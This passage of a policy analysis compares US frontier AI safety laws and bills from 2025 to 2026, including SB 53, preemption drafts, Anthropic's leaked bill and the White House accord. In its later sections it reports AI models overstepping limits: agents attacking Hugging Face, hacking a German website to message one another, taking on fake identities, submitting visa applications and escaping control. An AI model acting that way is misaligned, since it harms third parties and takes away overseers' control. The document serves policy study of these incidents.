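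ARI shared Anthropic's earlier worry that a company could comply by adopting a very weak framework. It added that if a developer found that a model already on sale posed a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not require it to reduce the risk. The developer might have to do so if its own framework included that commitment, but it could rewrite the framework. ARI wanted any federal law to let an agency set minimum standards, change which developers and incidents the law covers, and respond to emergencies.

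ARI was campaigning against preemption, so it had a motive to stress SB 53's weaknesses. But events in the law's first months support some of ARI's criticism. Bullock, who thinks California was right to begin with a light law, describes xAI's framework as "barebones" and says the state has no realistic way to make the company add detail. A federal agency with power over the quality of frameworks could require more detail.

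Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how laws in California, New York and Illinois would let developers follow a federal standard in place of the state's. A state agency first identifies a federal requirement that is substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal requirement. If it fails to follow that requirement, it violates state law.

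California and New York accept equivalent federal rules in place of their own only for reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois would also accept them for safety frameworks and independent audits. Companies avoid duplicate work, while the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough. These clauses also make a court less likely to find implied preemption, which can happen without an express preemption clause if a state law conflicts with the federal scheme. They could not protect the state laws from an express preemption clause. If companies sent their incident reports only to a federal agency, California's officials might have less evidence for the state's next law.

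### Ball's learning period

Ball's October 2025 draft statute combined disclosure with a learning period, a fixed time during which states could not make certain rules for AI developers. He explained it in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* and published the text separately (*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*).

Section 5 would require a company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years to publish a safety framework, including its criteria for stopping training or deployment. Because the threshold is based on spending, it could cover a company with no products. Ball's example was Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing to the public until it has built superintelligence. Section 5 would also require developers of language models for children to publish their model specs, as well as developers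 with 25 million monthly users if minors might use their products.

The draft revived a model spec requirement that Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed in 2024 and California had left out. It also partly revived their requirement for notice of major new capabilities. It defines the first time a model reaches a dangerous threshold in the company's framework as a critical safety incident, and it requires the framework to describe how the company will report such incidents. Ball left out whistleblower protection, though he had called it essential a year earlier.

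Section 6 sets up the learning period. For three years, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or "disclosure mandates", to the extent that the law regulated how they develop, train, evaluate or release models. Disclosure mandates include requirements to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations or safety assessments.

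States would therefore lose a way to gather evidence during the learning period. If New York found that federal frameworks left out failed tests, it could not require developers to publish them until the period ended. Ball's clause covers state disclosure requirements even for information that the federal law does not require. Ball had an argument for a single national disclosure rule, since companies would otherwise write several versions of similar documents, but that argument supports barring only duplicate requirements.

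The clause is also oddly narrow. A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties is not obviously about pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Read literally, section 6 would stop California from requiring a developer to publish the results of a hacking test, but would let the state bar the release of a model that failed the test. Ball, who admitted that his scoping was "imperfect", probably did not intend this. The draft's opening findings criticize state rules on the release of models, and a company could cite those findings in court.

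It is also unclear whether SB 53, which Newsom had signed a few weeks before, would have survived. In his explanation, Ball writes that states could not enact such laws during the three years, which suggests that older ones would stand. But the draft also forbids states to enforce laws that impose "new" obligations, without specifying what they must be newer than. A company could argue that SB 53's duties were new because they had not yet taken effect.

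After three years, section 6 would have "no further force or effect", while the disclosure duties would stay in force indefinitely. States would then recover their powers without having to ask Congress. But they would still need time to pass new laws, because the draft bars them from adopting laws as well as enforcing them. If Ball's act had taken effect in January 2026, the bar would have ended in January 2029. SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, and the RAISE Act is taking 22 months. At those speeds, a state bill introduced when the bar ended would take effect between January and November 2030.

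The draft does not require Congress to review the evidence before the learning period ends, and it provides for no hearing, report or vote. The Federal Trade Commission could make rules to carry out the disclosure duties, such as how to count users or format a document, but it would have to tailor them narrowly to that purpose. The Commerce Department could publish guidance on tests and safeguards, which would be voluntary unless the commission wrote it into its disclosure rules. Ball hoped that people would spend the three years reasoning together about what AI is and what they want from it, but his draft does not make anyone responsible for this.

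### Why Ball feared early state rules more

In *Be It Enacted*, Ball accepted that frontier models could give people significant help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. He thought this danger justified "modest policy action", but expected that detailed government rules for reducing it would cause more problems than they solved. He thought companies should choose their own safeguards and tell the public about them. Anyone a model injured could already sue under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. He considered this a large difference from the early internet, where a federal statute shielded websites from many lawsuits.

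Ball worried more about the number of state bills. He suspected that legislators, having failed to regulate social media, were turning their frustration on AI. Even if their laws did not conflict, the number of them could distract developers and limit what they built. He compared the chance that those limits would be wise to "a spin of the roulette wheel". He thought a few years without new state rules would be a small loss next to that risk, and that disclosure was a modest thing to ask of some of the richest companies in history in exchange.

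Colorado gives Ball some support. The state passed an AI law aimed mainly at discrimination, and companies had to prepare for it amid a long argument over whether it would work. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes how the U.S. Justice Department intervened against the law in court, the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days later. Colorado's legislators then replaced it with a narrower one. Ball could reasonably see the original law as a premature rule that wasted everyone's time. But the state and the courts corrected the mistake without a national learning period, so the case is weaker evidence that bad state rules will last.

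State laws on frontier safety are also too similar to be a good example of a patchwork. States have mostly copied one another, and Bullock calls the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois "substantially identical". Ball's argument is more persuasive for pricing and discrimination, where state laws differ more.

Ball also cited Bullock's view that preemption works best where people already agree on the right regulatory framework, and conceded that no such agreement existed on AI. He thought this uncertainty was a reason for everyone to wait. It could equally be a reason to let a few states try different rules, so that Congress would have results to study. The better choice depends on whether a bad state rule would do more lasting damage than having no rule. Ball's draft protects against bad state rules, but if a dangerous model arrived in the second year, protection would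 depend on developers' own safeguards, the threat of lawsuits, and whatever Congress or the rest of the federal government could do in time.

### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

Obernolte and Trahan released their Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, which lets people criticize the text before anyone formally introduces it. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that AI policy could be "built to last" only if both parties wrote it.

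Its disclosure section follows SB 53 closely, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and the same deadlines for incident reports, but the penalties are much larger, at up to $1 million a day. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* also describes private auditors, called independent verification organizations. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license these auditors, who would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

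The draft gives federal officials more room to add rules than Ball's does. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Commerce Department could set minimum quality standards and update important definitions. Bullock considers this power one of the draft's best features, because Commerce could reject an empty framework that California would have to accept. CAISI would also set minimum requirements for audits. Its authorized budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, so it could hire people who can understand what companies send it.

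But Bullock found a gap in how the draft enforced audits. CAISI could penalize a developer that refused to hire an auditor or withheld records. If the auditor reported inadequate safeguards, though, the draft did not clearly require the developer to improve them. CAISI might try to write such a requirement under its general powers, but courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. The government could therefore learn from an audit exactly what was wrong with the water utility developer's filter and still be unable to make the company fix it.

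In exchange, section 121 would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It listed only two other California laws as preempted, the one requiring summaries of training data and part of one requiring labels in AI-generated media. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

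Bullock expected courts to read the clause more broadly than Trahan's office did. The draft defines development to include training a model and deciding, before deployment, whether it meets "applicable safety or capability thresholds". A California law that barred the release of a model that failed a hacking test would fall within that definition. Ball's draft is nearly the reverse, since it names disclosure but doesn't seem to cover release bans.

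California might try to avoid the problem by banning the sale of such a model, since the draft leaves states free to regulate deployment and use. Bullock doubted that this would work. The Supreme Court has struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. A court could likewise judge an AI law by its practical effect rather than its label. The words "specifically regulating" are narrower than "relating to", which can cover any law with a connection to the subject, but probably broader than "expressly regulates". No earlier preemption statute uses them, so their scope is uncertain.

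A narrower clause might have satisfied many critics. Bullock thought replacing the three state disclosure laws with a stronger federal version would be "a very reasonable compromise". He objected mainly to losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and their dangers perhaps harder to deny. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling".

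Trahan's office presented the three-year sunset as an answer to this worry, saying it would force Congress "to remain engaged". The sunset would give companies a reason to ask for a new law before their protection ended, but the summary does not list a report to Congress on what the disclosures and audits had revealed. Section 122 requires a report from the Government Accountability Office on federal rules that hold back AI innovation. Section 321 comes closer, with a report on whether existing measures protect model weights from theft. Neither section requires a vote or an assessment of whether companies need binding safety rules.

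State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident and audit reports. They might learn from these that every frontier developer's safeguards had the same flaw, but until the preemption expired, their legislatures could not require developers to fix it during development.

### What three years without state rules could cost

In the earlier worked example, learning first was better than acting now only if the government was likely enough to act on the evidence. A learning period lowers this chance because it prevents the states from acting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that once evidence of a danger appears, at least one important state has a 20 percent chance each year of adopting a good rule, and Congress has a 5 percent chance. Suppose also that a rule in California or New York would be enough to change what the major companies do.

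If state lawmakers and Congress can both act, the chance that neither does in a given year is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The chance of a rule within three years is then 1 − 0.76³, or about 56 percent. If only Congress can act, it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. When a tenth of the harm came before a later rule, learning first beat acting now only if the chance of that rule was above 40 percent. Learning first is therefore the better choice in this case only without preemption.

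The sunset on preemption makes a rule more likely after the third year. By the end of the fifth year, the chance of a rule is 50 percent with preemption and 75 percent without it. But more of the harm may have happened by then. If 40 percent of it has, learning first is the better choice only if the chance of a rule is above 67 percent, which it is only without preemption.

A better federal disclosure law could make up the difference if it raised Congress's chance of passing a safety rule, in this example from 5 percent to 24 percent a year. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would produce better evidence than SB 53, because auditors would see inside companies and Commerce could demand fuller reports. But audits alone probably wouldn't make Congress almost five times as likely to act. The calculation also ignores the harm from bad state rules, which is Ball's main concern. If half of the states'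 rules were harmful, their net contribution could be close to zero or negative.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. On October 16, Politico published a different draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In 2024, Anthropic had worried about a law that required only transparency. Its draft would also let a court block a dangerous model, but with tight limits on that power.

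*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the conditions for suspending a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to petition a federal court to do so.

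According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge could issue a temporary order without first notifying the company, so the procedure might be quick in an emergency if Commerce already had its evidence.

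Much of that evidence would come from evaluators, who would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators could certify their own qualifications, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In the water utility case, the developer could legally choose an evaluator that tested its filter only in English.

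Commerce also could not set standards for what counts as a safe model. If models from all five frontier developers had the same flaw, Commerce could ask a court to block each model that met the conditions, but it could not write a rule requiring every developer to fix the flaw. The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim wrote that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could then adopt stronger general rules. Hashim argued that the draft could block such rules for years, at a time when stronger state laws were close.

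Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research. He thought Anthropic wanted courts involved to protect itself from a capricious administration, which in June had used export controls to force the company to withdraw a model. A developer can have a fair reason to want a judge's protection, but a rule written to prevent abuse of one company would also limit a careful regulator dealing with its less careful rivals.

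*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said Anthropic still believed that Congress should override state AI safety laws only for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "scalpel-like". He said common federal rules made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents. Anthropic would revise the draft, he said, to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls.

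Cimino said openly that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any AI safety law that did not also limit regulation. He may be right about what it takes to pass a bill, but this means Anthropic was offering limits on regulation early in the negotiation. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near the very strong standard that Anthropic had said should come first. He also thought courts should review a decision to block a frontier model after officials made it, not before, because some mistakes with AI could be impossible to undo.

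Anthropic's position moved further in the following weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in November, the company's chief executive proposed legislation that would require tests and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. In a later post, which 凤凰网科技 published in Chinese as *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he wrote that federal preemption should mainly set a floor and conceded that the leaked draft's clause was too broad. "Mainly" leaves room for exceptions, and if these were disclosure and incident reporting, as Cimino's statement suggests, states could write stricter safety rules but could not demand the extra information they might need to write them well.

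### What each text blocks, permits and prompts

In the table, a text permits a later rule if it leaves someone the power to make one, and prompts a later rule if it requires a review or sets a date or event that pushes someone to consider such a rule.

| Text | Later rules it blocks | Later rules it permits | What could prompt a later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No rules made by Congress or other states | Any that California's legislature passes | Yearly recommendations on definitions, with no vote required |
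| California, New York and Illinois clauses on equivalent federal standards | None | Federal standards that replace matching state duties, if at least about as strict | Nothing automatic, since a state agency must first approve the federal standard |
| Ball's draft, October 2025 | State rules for developers in four areas, including disclosure, for three years | Federal rules on how to disclose, and state rules in the four areas after three years | The end of the three years, with no review of the evidence |
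| Obernolte and Trahan draft, June 2026 | State rules on model development, for three years | Federal standards for disclosures and audits, and state rules on development after three years | The end of the three years, with no required report on whether safety rules are needed |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | State rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and state suspensions of models over catastrophic risk | New laws from Congress, and court orders against individual models | An evaluator's warning, which could lead to a court order but not a general rule |

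## What moved US governments beyond disclosure in 2026

No disclosure law in force in 2026 automatically turned a test result or an incident into a safety rule, so officials and legislators had to decide whether to act on what they learned. By early December, Illinois had enacted a law that goes further than disclosure. The White House had received voluntary promises from six companies, and members of Congress had written three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills had become law.

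Supporters of disclosure can claim some credit for governments moving beyond it, while critics think a series of alarming incidents caused the shift. The dates help test these claims, because an attack in July can't explain why a bill passed in May.

### Illinois and the June executive order

The Illinois legislature passed its frontier AI law, SB 315, in May 2026, and the governor signed it in July. Like the laws in California and New York, it centers on safety frameworks and incident reports. From 2028, it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. No state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audit requirement regulates a company's conduct, but it doesn't by itself keep a model off the market if the auditor finds a problem.

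Illinois legislators can't have learned much from California's disclosures by May. SB 53 had been in force for less than five months, its incident reports were confidential, and the first public summary of them was not due until 2027. The legislators could copy from the laws enacted in California and New York, which probably made the Illinois law easier to write and pass but probably didn't supply the evidence for its toughest requirement, audits. Audits had been proposed earlier, in SB 1047, which would have required them from 2026, and in an early version of SB 53, which would have required them from 2030.

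Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* gave a more political explanation. Opponents of AI regulation had spent a year trying to keep the federal government from acting, by disrupting executive orders, pushing for preemption and stalling a federal framework. With no federal rules in place, Illinois wrote its own.

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their models, mainly to strengthen cybersecurity. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies could let national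 security agencies examine their most capable hacking models for 30 days, but that the order gave the agencies no power to stop a launch.

Officials were worried about AI hacking before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. State disclosure laws probably contributed little to that concern, since confidential reports under SB 53 go to a state office. The model reports that companies must publish under the law may have added to it, though.

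The reviews may also be less voluntary than they sound. That same month, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, which would make other developers hesitate to refuse a review. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, the government was already deciding which models could be released, with no statute governing those decisions.

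The administration also kept the details of its framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026), 28 groups asked Trump to publish it. They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. The groups accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules. They also warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. A government can examine an unreleased model more closely by testing it than by reading any published report, but legislators can't base a rule on results and standards they haven't seen.

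### Incidents that reached Washington

The attack on Hugging Face got Congress's attention. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). By September the Senate was investigating OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Hugging Face had caught the intruders itself, so the attack would probably have come to light even without SB 53.

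In another breakout, in May, OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. Reuters revealed this on September 4 and reported that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet, according to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. If the company did not know until the summer, a law requiring prompt reports would have revealed the breakout only a few weeks sooner. The government would have needed a rule that made OpenAI monitor its agents more closely to learn of it in May.

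Irwin also mentions a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which an Anthropic model took on multiple fake identities. This evidence came from a government's own research, but not the US government's.

In October, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The department presumably had the applications on file, though it may have needed Anthropic to explain where they came from. The White House's new AI task force responded by telling companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. Gold called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

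### Insiders who went public

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that Coxon said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Coxon's resignation letter drew more than 100 million views on X within days. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits the letter with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto the same bill.

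Former insiders testified to the New York City Council on October 5. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reported that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk of losing control of AI was. The companies had published safety reports for years but apparently still could not answer the question legislators most wanted to ask.

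SB 53's whistleblower section protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. Coxon published the year's most influential warning outside those channels, as an open letter on X. Like earlier warnings from OpenAI employees, the letter showed senators that researchers were frightened but did not specify which test a model should have to pass.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says that a House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds directly to the statement. As a first step, the bill would gather more evidence by having CAISI, the federal AI standards center, track how well AI systems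 can develop their successors.

Kokotajlo gave a similar warning, with specific numbers, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he said that about a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and that companies with fully automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would fully automate research by the end of 2028.

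### The White House accord

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House. It contained four safety commitments and no dates. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

In October he named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, but their first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They gave themselves 120 days from October 15, or until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology, and commissioned a report on its risks from the president's science advisers.

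Emil Michael of the Defense Department will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). California's SB 53 leaves out most such incidents unless someone is hurt. If companies use Michael's system honestly, federal officials could soon know far more about near misses than California does. But those officials could decide not to share any of it with Congress or the public.

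The accord got its dates on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
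| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In the earlier water utility example, the developer could hire an auditor on December 31, release its model in January before the auditor had tested the filter in any language, and still have kept its promise.

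Still, the voluntary approach is faster. The companies agreed on dates about three months after signing the accord, and they should have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires an audit. But Illinois can punish a company that refuses, while the White House would have to rely on embarrassment or on some other power, as it did with export controls.

### Three bills to block dangerous models

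The three main federal bills in early December were the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and give the government power to block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues point out that none would override stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three bills, on July 23 as a narrower successor to their June draft. It set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's later revision is the least prescriptive of the three bills and has no binding federal safety standards, though officials could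 still block a model.

Trahan may have dropped preemption from the FRONTIER Act because she had lost the Republican partner who wanted it, rather than because of the summer's incidents. That partner, Obernolte, is not formally on the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organizations to do the testing. Under SB 53, the water utility developer could release its model after publishing a bad result, but the MONITOR Act would make it wait for approval.

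The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, goes furthest. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. An evaluator at the water utility developer could try the filter in Spanish without waiting for an employee to report the problem. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

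Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim for its losses. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

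Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029. Kokotajlo guesses there is about an even chance that companies will have automated their research by then.

### Why nothing passed

Some of the delay was ordinary congressional business. The Senate was on recess until September 14, even as the German incident and other bad news came out. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Associated Press then asked members of both parties about the chances of an AI bill, and they expected nothing to move. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, noted that Congress hadn't finished a budget either. Warner said, "We never do anything until we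 have a holy heck moment."

Worried members of Congress also had no single proposal to rally behind. Kennedy wanted a shutdown mechanism, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

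The proposed preemption of state AI laws made agreement harder. The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators who wanted the blocking power had to weigh it against losing California's and Illinois's laws.

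The bills raise some reasonable concerns. A licensing office can be slow, and the largest companies can best afford to comply with its requirements. The groups that wanted the White House framework published had raised a similar worry about reviews that favor large labs. Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act argued for focusing on the biggest developers so that smaller ones could spend their time on technology instead of paperwork.

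Industry opposition is harder to blame than usual, at least judging by public statements. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Rahm Emanuel, Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that no industry had ever come to him asking for regulation like this. But a chief executive can sincerely want rules in general while his company's lobbyists oppose a particular bill or ask for preemption in return, as in Anthropic's leaked draft a month later.

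All three bills are running out of time. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, since the bills have mostly Democratic sponsors. The bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and his June order avoided mandatory licensing.

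### Where the evidence came from

The table lists what each step requires and the evidence that seems to have mattered most. The last column is a judgment about what would probably have happened without California's and New York's disclosure laws.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Main evidence or pressure behind it | Likely without the disclosure laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits binding from 2028 | Earlier state laws, and the lack of federal rules | Probably not in this form |
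| June order on early access to models | In force, but voluntary for companies | Concern about AI hacking, before the July attack | Probably |
| September accord and December auditor deadline | Voluntary | Visible incidents and public warnings from insiders | Probably |
| October demand that companies report rogue behavior | A demand backed by no new rule | The visa applications | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | State disclosure laws, then the summer's incidents | Perhaps, but with different text |
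| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Incidents, and the White House's own release reviews | Probably |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Incidents and warnings from experts | Probably, but with more left to invent |

None of the seven steps rests mainly on a document that SB 53 forced a company to produce. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act gave their reasons in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and the growing number of experts giving warnings. Politicians tend to mention events that voters have heard of, so a press release may understate what a sponsor's staff learned from less newsworthy documents, though most of those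 that mattered were confidential.

### What the disclosure laws contributed

Disclosure laws did shape the wording of the bills. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Legislators can spend months arguing over how many deaths or how much damage should count as catastrophic. Congress could start with figures that California had already settled and the companies had already built into their procedures. The SAFE AI Act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would add evaluators and penalties.

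The laws also gave people practical experience. For example, one of Ziosi's co-authors on the Carnegie report moved to the California office that receives the incident reports. A new federal regulator is easier to staff if some people have already done similar work for a state.

Some supporters of disclosure also pushed for binding rules. Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate on September 16 asking for binding federal safety standards. Kokotajlo and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, both signed the letter, which ARI (2026) published. Neither man treated a disclosure law as the end point, though both had wanted more than disclosure from the start.

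But the signatories wrote that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models", and that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts demanded a strong response. In their view, outsiders could not tell what these models could do or whether the companies were keeping their own safety commitments. They wanted the government to set mandatory standards, independent evaluators to examine models before companies used them, even internally, and states to remain free to go further.

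The letter mostly criticizes voluntary transparency, so a defender of disclosure could call for a better disclosure law, but that reply is only partly convincing. SB 53 was in force throughout the summer but apparently did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. It would also have been hard to detect the German incident through any disclosure law while OpenAI's own staff were unaware of it.

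The incidents seem to explain the timing of what happened after July better than the disclosure laws do, but they have not produced a binding federal rule either. By December, Warner's "holy heck moment" had arguably arrived several times, and an accord, some deadlines and three bills had followed. The only enacted law on the list passed before the Hugging Face attack, in a state that was building on other states' disclosure laws. That is only one law, but it is some evidence that a legislature can act without a shock.

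California officials might also have known more if the legislature had kept the stricter incident rules it cut from SB 53, the state's disclosure law. OpenAI might then have routinely reported at least some of its more than 80 losses of control to the state, and other developers might have reported comparable cases. Officials could have used those reports to judge whether OpenAI was unusual, instead of having to sue it first.
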